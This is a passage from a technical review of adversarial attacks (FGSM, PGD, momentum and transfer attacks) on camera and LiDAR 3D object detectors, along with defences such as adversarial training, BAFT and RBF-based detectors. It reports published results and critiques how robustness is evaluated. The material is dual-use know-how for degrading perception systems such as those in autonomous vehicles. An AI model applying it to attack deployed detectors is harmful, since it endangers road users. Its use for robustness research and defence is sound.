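The gap in mAP is larger under FGSM, but the researchers measured the features only under PGD10. The first step of PGD10 isn't a substitute for FGSM, because it normally uses only part of the budget. The false boxes in the BEV map are therefore a plausible cause of FGSM's damage, but the evidence comes from one example attacked with PGD10. Repeating the feature measurement with FGSM and counting the false boxes over the whole validation set would be a much stronger test.

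### Missed, false and misplaced boxes

A full breakdown of FGSM's damage would count missed objects, false boxes and misplaced boxes, but the scores from Zhu and colleagues allow only a partial one. NDS weights mAP and average box quality equally, so average box quality is 2 × NDS − mAP. The table compares noise with FGSM at budgets that leave nearly the same mAP.

| Detector | FGSM budget | mAP, noise | mAP, FGSM | Box quality, clean | Box quality, noise | Box quality, FGSM |
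|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.1 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 58.8 | 48.7 | 37.6 |
| BEVDepth | 8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 13.6 |
| BEVDet | 8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 45.2 | 17.9 | 15.0 |

FGSM lowers box quality more than noise does, even when mAP is almost equal. The difference is largest for BEVFormer, whose box quality falls by 10.1 points under noise and 21.2 under FGSM. This fits how FGSM works, since it perturbs the image to raise the training loss, which includes box errors as well as class errors. The comparison is less reliable for BEVDepth and BEVDet because, under the nuScenes rule for classes with very low recall, poor box quality can also reflect missed objects.

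The calculation can't separate missed objects from false boxes, since both lower mAP. Example images from Choi and Tian's study of 2D detectors offer some guidance, though the study did not count false boxes. In these images, attacks on objectness at ε = 4 produced many false boxes, and PGD10 was more effective than FGSM. Attacks on class or position sometimes produced them too, but far fewer.

The type of error also depends on the attacker's goal. *TOG* (2020) describes separate attacks that make the detector miss objects, report false ones or mislabel them. In an image of a person on a bicycle, the false-object attack made the detector output many confident false boxes. The mislabeling attack kept the original boxes but made the detector label the person and bicycle as a dog and a horse. The error breakdown for one attack loss therefore may not hold for another.

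*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) reports tests of attacks that change only patches of background. An attack designed to create false detections of people lowered mAP by about 8 per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5, while an untargeted attack lowered it by about 38 per cent. These false detections directly affect the AP of only one class, so the smaller drop doesn't show that false boxes are harmless. The untargeted result shows that an attacker can considerably reduce a 2D detector's accuracy without changing the pixels of the objects themselves.

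## Tests on unseen detectors and on detectors trained against attacks

Most of the results so far come from white-box attacks on normally trained detectors, where iterative attacks usually do more damage than single-step ones. That gap could change if the attacker lacks access to the detector or if the detector was trained on attacked inputs. Without access, the attacker has to compute the perturbation on another model, and a perturbation refined over many steps may fit that model too closely to work on the detector. A detector trained on single-step attacks may learn to resist those but not iterative ones.

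### Transfer between image classifiers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that multi-step adversarial examples transferred somewhat less well between ImageNet classifiers than single-step ones. They concluded that single-step methods were the best choice against a model the attacker can't see.

Dong and colleagues found the same for the plain iterative attack, but adding momentum reversed the order. The table shows the percentage of images that each of three classifiers got wrong when the attacker computed the changes on Inception v3 and limited them to 16 levels per pixel.

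| Classifier attacked | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM fooled Inception v3, the source model, on every image, but its adversarial examples transferred worst to other models. Dong and colleagues argue that I-FGSM greedily follows the gradient at each step and ends at a local maximum specific to the source model. Momentum gives more weight to directions that persist from step to step, which other models are more likely to share.

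### From a segmentation model to a detector

Zhang and colleagues tested how well all three of their attacks transfer to LiDAR detectors. They computed the shifts on a PointNet++ model, which reads raw points and was trained for semantic segmentation (giving each point a class), then fed the shifted clouds to the eight detectors. The table gives the mAP ratio (%) on KITTI at 10 cm, with the direct PGD attack for comparison.

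| Detector | Direct PGD | FGM, transferred | MI-FGM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 59.35 | 41.92 | 48.09 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24 | 70.77 | 54.63 | 59.95 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 60.62 | 44.06 | 47.43 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 68.53 | 54.97 | 61.72 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 54.07 | 37.68 | 43.20 |
| PointPillar | 7.28 | 86.18 | 76.56 | 80.23 |
| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 69.39 | 52.69 | 62.15 |
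| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 66.70 | 51.68 | 56.88 |

The iterative attacks did more damage than single-step FGM on every detector. MI-FGM always did the most, and FGM did 59 to 74 per cent as much. These results don't contradict the early finding on classifiers, because Zhang and colleagues tested no iterative attack without momentum. They describe PGD as MI-FGM with a random start, so momentum alone may not explain why MI-FGM transferred better than PGD.

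For SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A², the choice of source model mattered more than the number of steps. One step on the segmentation model left SECOND with 59.35 per cent of its mAP, whereas 40 steps of PGD on SECOND itself left 70.80 per cent. The more damaging attack therefore required no knowledge of SECOND's weights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of direct attacks on voxel detectors, whose gradients don't account for points that move from one voxel to another. PointNet++ has no voxels and gives each point its own gradient, so points cross no voxel boundaries while the attacker computes their shifts. The attack can therefore deform an object in ways that remain after the detector sorts the points into voxels.

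PointPillar showed the opposite pattern, losing nearly all of its mAP to direct PGD but less than a quarter to the transferred attacks. Its weakness seems to depend on how it encodes each point's offset within a column, which attacks generated on a segmentation model are unlikely to exploit. A transfer test alone would make PointPillar look like the most robust of the eight detectors.

### Transfer between detectors

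The attacks ranked similarly when the training data changed. Zhang and colleagues computed the shifts on detectors trained on Waymo and applied them to detectors trained on KITTI, and PGD did more damage than FGM in all eight cases. The average mAP ratio was 64.45 per cent under PGD and 79.46 under FGM. The gap was widest for 3DSSD, which kept 37.07 per cent under PGD and 75.18 under FGM. MI-FGM was weaker than FGM by 0.5 points on SECOND and 2.7 on PointPillar, so an iterative attack doesn't always transfer better.

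The tests that used adversarial examples made on one detector to attack another used only PGD. Examples from PointRCNN were among the most effective, leaving SECOND with 49.77 per cent of its mAP and Part-A² with 52.59 per cent. PointPillar kept between 80 and 95 per cent of its mAP under examples from any other detector.

For camera and fusion detectors, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better between similar architectures and that having a BEV map made little difference. They report one set of transfer scores instead of separate scores for FGSM and PGD10, so it remains unclear whether iterative attacks also transfer better than single-step ones between camera detectors.

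### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training tries to make a model robust by attacking it throughout training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the perturbation. The developer runs an attack on each batch of training inputs, computes the loss on the perturbed inputs and updates the weights to lower it. The attack has to run again after each update because the old perturbations may no longer work against the model with its new weights.

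This repetition makes single-step attacks attractive. An ordinary training update needs one gradient computation, and each attack step adds another. If every gradient computation took the same time, a detector that normally trains in two days would need about four days with FGSM and almost 12 weeks with a 40-step attack.

Training on FGSM examples to save computation can leave a model vulnerable to iterative attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Its accuracy was 90.3 per cent on clean images, 95.1 per cent under FGSM and zero under PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed the weakness. Their PGD-trained classifier still got almost half the images right under PGD.

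### How a model learns to defeat one step

Training against FGSM rewards a low loss at the single point that FGSM reaches. The model can lower the loss there by becoming robust, or by changing the shape of the loss so that the full step computed from the gradient at the clean input no longer does harm. The loss in the earlier one-value example had such a shape. At a budget of 1, the full step did not raise the loss, but a step half as long did. Such a model passes the single-step test but is still vulnerable to a smaller change.

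Researchers call this gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) found that classifiers trained on single-step examples developed sharp curvature around the training data. Taking a small random step before the gradient step moved the attack out of the curved area and made it much more effective. Single-step examples computed on an undefended model also remained effective because they didn't use the misleading gradient. A transfer attack can therefore expose a weakness that a white-box single-step attack misses.

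Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed models to the training set. The model being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradient.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that single-step training can work but may also fail suddenly. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget and tested the trained classifiers with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of 8 levels.

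| Training examples | Clean images | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

With a random start and a moderate step size, training with one gradient per attack protected the model almost as well as training with seven. With a larger step, the protection disappeared, and accuracy under PGD could fall to zero within a few passes through the training data while accuracy under FGSM stayed high. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, because the model had fitted the single-step attack and lost its resistance to other changes to the input. They could detect it during training by running PGD on a small part of the training data.

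These numbers are for classifiers. A detector has many outputs and a more complicated loss, so it may not fail at the same point or to the same extent. But the same mechanism could occur in a detector, and a single-step test can't distinguish a robust detector from one with a misleading gradient.

### Defences that depend on an outdated attack

A defence can also look effective because the tester computed the attack before applying the defence. Zhang and colleagues rotated attacked point clouds by 22.5 degrees before detection, then rotated the resulting boxes back. PointPillar's mAP ratio under PGD at 10 cm rose from 7.28 to 59.52 per cent.

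They repeated the test with an adaptive attack, which computed the shifts on the rotated cloud. PointPillar's ratio was 7.66 per cent, so almost all the benefit had disappeared. Flipping the cloud gave 41.73 per cent against the original attack and 8.62 per cent against the adaptive one. For PointPillar, these simple changes to the input made existing adversarial examples less effective but left the detector almost as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

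Retraining a detector changes its weights, so adversarial examples computed on the old version may fail against the new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. Attacks on PointPillar are especially sensitive to such changes. The version trained on KITTI kept 90.69 per cent of its mAP against PGD examples computed on the version trained on Waymo, even though neither version had any protection.

### Balanced adversarial focal training

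Zhang and colleagues trained their eight detectors on attacked point clouds in two ways. They generated each example with a budget of 5 cm and, to save time, one iteration of PGD. Conventional adversarial training, which added these examples to the training data, improved the scores under attack but lowered the clean mAP of seven detectors.

Their alternative, balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), computes the loss on a clean cloud and on its attacked version, then gives more weight to whichever the detector finds harder. It first turns the two losses into shares:

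p_clean = exp(−L_clean) / (exp(−L_clean) + exp(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean.

Each share p then gives a weight

w = −(1 − p)² log p + 0.5,

and BAFT rescales the two weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if the clean loss is 0.5 and the adversarial loss is 1.5, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The final weights are about 0.30 for the clean cloud and 0.70 for the attacked one. The constant 0.5 keeps either weight from becoming too small.

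The next table gives the mAP on KITTI after normal training, conventional adversarial training (AT) and BAFT. The attack is PGD at 10 cm, twice the training budget.

| Detector | Normal, clean | Normal, PGD | AT, clean | AT, PGD | BAFT, clean | BAFT, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 49.30 | 65.62 | 84.99 | 70.35 | 77.27 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.36 | 59.67 | 73.19 | 69.71 | 76.61 | 78.42 |
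| PDV | 75.91 | 46.77 | 71.65 | 87.61 | 74.34 | 76.61 |
| PointPillar | 67.22 | 4.90 | 64.69 | 47.16 | 65.16 | 44.94 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 56.22 | 72.68 | 83.29 | 74.12 | 82.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 35.37 | 73.31 | 60.53 | 75.23 | 67.48 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 13.63 | 69.90 | 34.67 | 71.33 | 31.81 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 10.49 | 70.94 | 38.36 | 72.27 | 35.24 |

BAFT gave a higher clean mAP than conventional training on all eight detectors but a lower mAP under attack on six, so it mainly trades some resistance to attack for clean accuracy. On PDV, it also did better than adding the two losses, which gave an mAP of 73.59 on clean clouds and 72.48 under attack.

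Zhang and colleagues tested the adversarially trained detectors against PGD, an iterative attack. The PGD scores for normally trained detectors match those from the 40-step tests, so the scores for the adversarially trained ones presumably come from 40 steps as well. The paper doesn't say whether they recomputed the attack on each trained detector. If they did, PointPillar, PV-RCNN, 3DSSD and PointRCNN gained real resistance to many-step attacks, and none of them suffered the total collapse seen in classifiers.

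Some of the scores can't measure worst-case robustness. After conventional training, SECOND scored 19 mAP points higher on attacked point clouds than on clean ones, PDV 16 points higher and Part-A² 11 points higher. An attacker can always leave the cloud unchanged, so the worst-case mAP can't exceed the clean mAP.

All four detectors with such scores, including Voxel-RCNN after BAFT, are voxel detectors. One cause may be that Zhang and colleagues reversed the attack direction for voxel detectors, and the reversed direction might not be the harmful one after retraining.

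The shifts may also have helped the detector locate objects. The attacker uses the true boxes to compute the gradient, so the shifts contain traces of where the objects are, and a detector trained on similar shifts could learn to use those traces. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found this effect, which they called label leaking, in classifiers trained on single-step examples. It could explain why the FGSM-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues did better on attacked images than on clean ones. However, Kurakin and colleagues saw the effect with single-step attacks, so it is a less certain explanation for a 40-step test.

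The step size of the training attack is also unclear. If Zhang and colleagues kept their usual ε/30, the single iteration moved each point only 0.17 cm from its random start, and most of the shift was random. If they used a step close to the full 5 cm, the method resembled that of Wong and colleagues. Testing the trained detectors with FGM and freshly computed PGD, in both directions and from several random starts, would show how much resistance each detector gained.

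### P-FGSM and curriculum training

*Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection* (*Sensors*, 2025), a later attempt to protect PointPillar, combines a new attack, a modified detector and a training schedule. It uses single-step examples for both training and testing.

The attack, P-FGSM, moves points along the sign of a gradient. For points on objects, the gradient comes from the detector's class and box losses plus the loss of PointNet, a separate segmentation model. For background points, it comes only from Cylinder3D, another segmentation model. P-FGSM is therefore partly a white-box attack and partly a transfer attack.

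The researchers also assign larger weights to nearby points and to points on objects, to make them move further. But one of their formulas multiplies the gradient by the weights before taking its sign. Positive weights don't change the sign, so under that formula every coordinate moves by the same amount. Another formula seems to apply the weights after taking the sign, which would have the intended effect.

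The altered detector, Pillar-RBFN, has three radial basis function networks between PointPillar's feature extractor and the part that outputs boxes. Their units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, as in the RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on digits. Training runs for 100 epochs (passes through the data):

| Epochs | Training data | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
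| First 25 | Clean frames, ordered by difficulty | The original PointPillar parts |
| Next 50 | Clean and attacked frames | All parts |
| Last 25 | Attacked frames only | The added networks |

In one version, the perturbation size also changes during training and is meant to grow as the detector's loss falls. This raised mAP by about one point compared with fixed sizes.

Most of the reported resistance came from the added networks. Without adversarial training, the original PointPillar lost 47.22 points of mAP as the perturbation magnitude rose from 1 to 10, while Pillar-RBFN lost 3.51. The full training method reduced the drop to 2.84 points.

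The researchers didn't test the trained detector against an iterative attack. They acknowledge that they examined only FGSM-based attacks, whose perturbations may follow fixed patterns. The results therefore show that the detector resists P-FGSM, but not whether it would resist an attack with many steps.

The slope of a radial basis unit in the added networks is steepest at one width from the unit's centre. It is about 18 times smaller at three widths and more than 30,000 times smaller at five. If many units operate that far from their centres, the detector's gradient could be too weak or too distorted to guide a single-step attack, even if small, harmful changes to the input exist.

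The segmentation models in P-FGSM avoid this problem, since their gradients don't pass through the added networks. But attacks made with them may be a weak test of a detector based on PointPillar. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, single-step shifts from a segmentation model did little damage even to the ordinary PointPillar, which is very vulnerable to direct PGD.

Without perturbations, Pillar-RBFN had an mAP of 92.32 and PV-RCNN had 95.86, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 71.03 for PV-RCNN. Added objects and different scoring settings may explain part of the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about which frames it used for testing. Its description of one robustness test refers to attacked training frames, but the caption to the results refers to the evaluation frames. If the detectors were trained on the test frames, their scores would be weak evidence of robustness on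 new roads.
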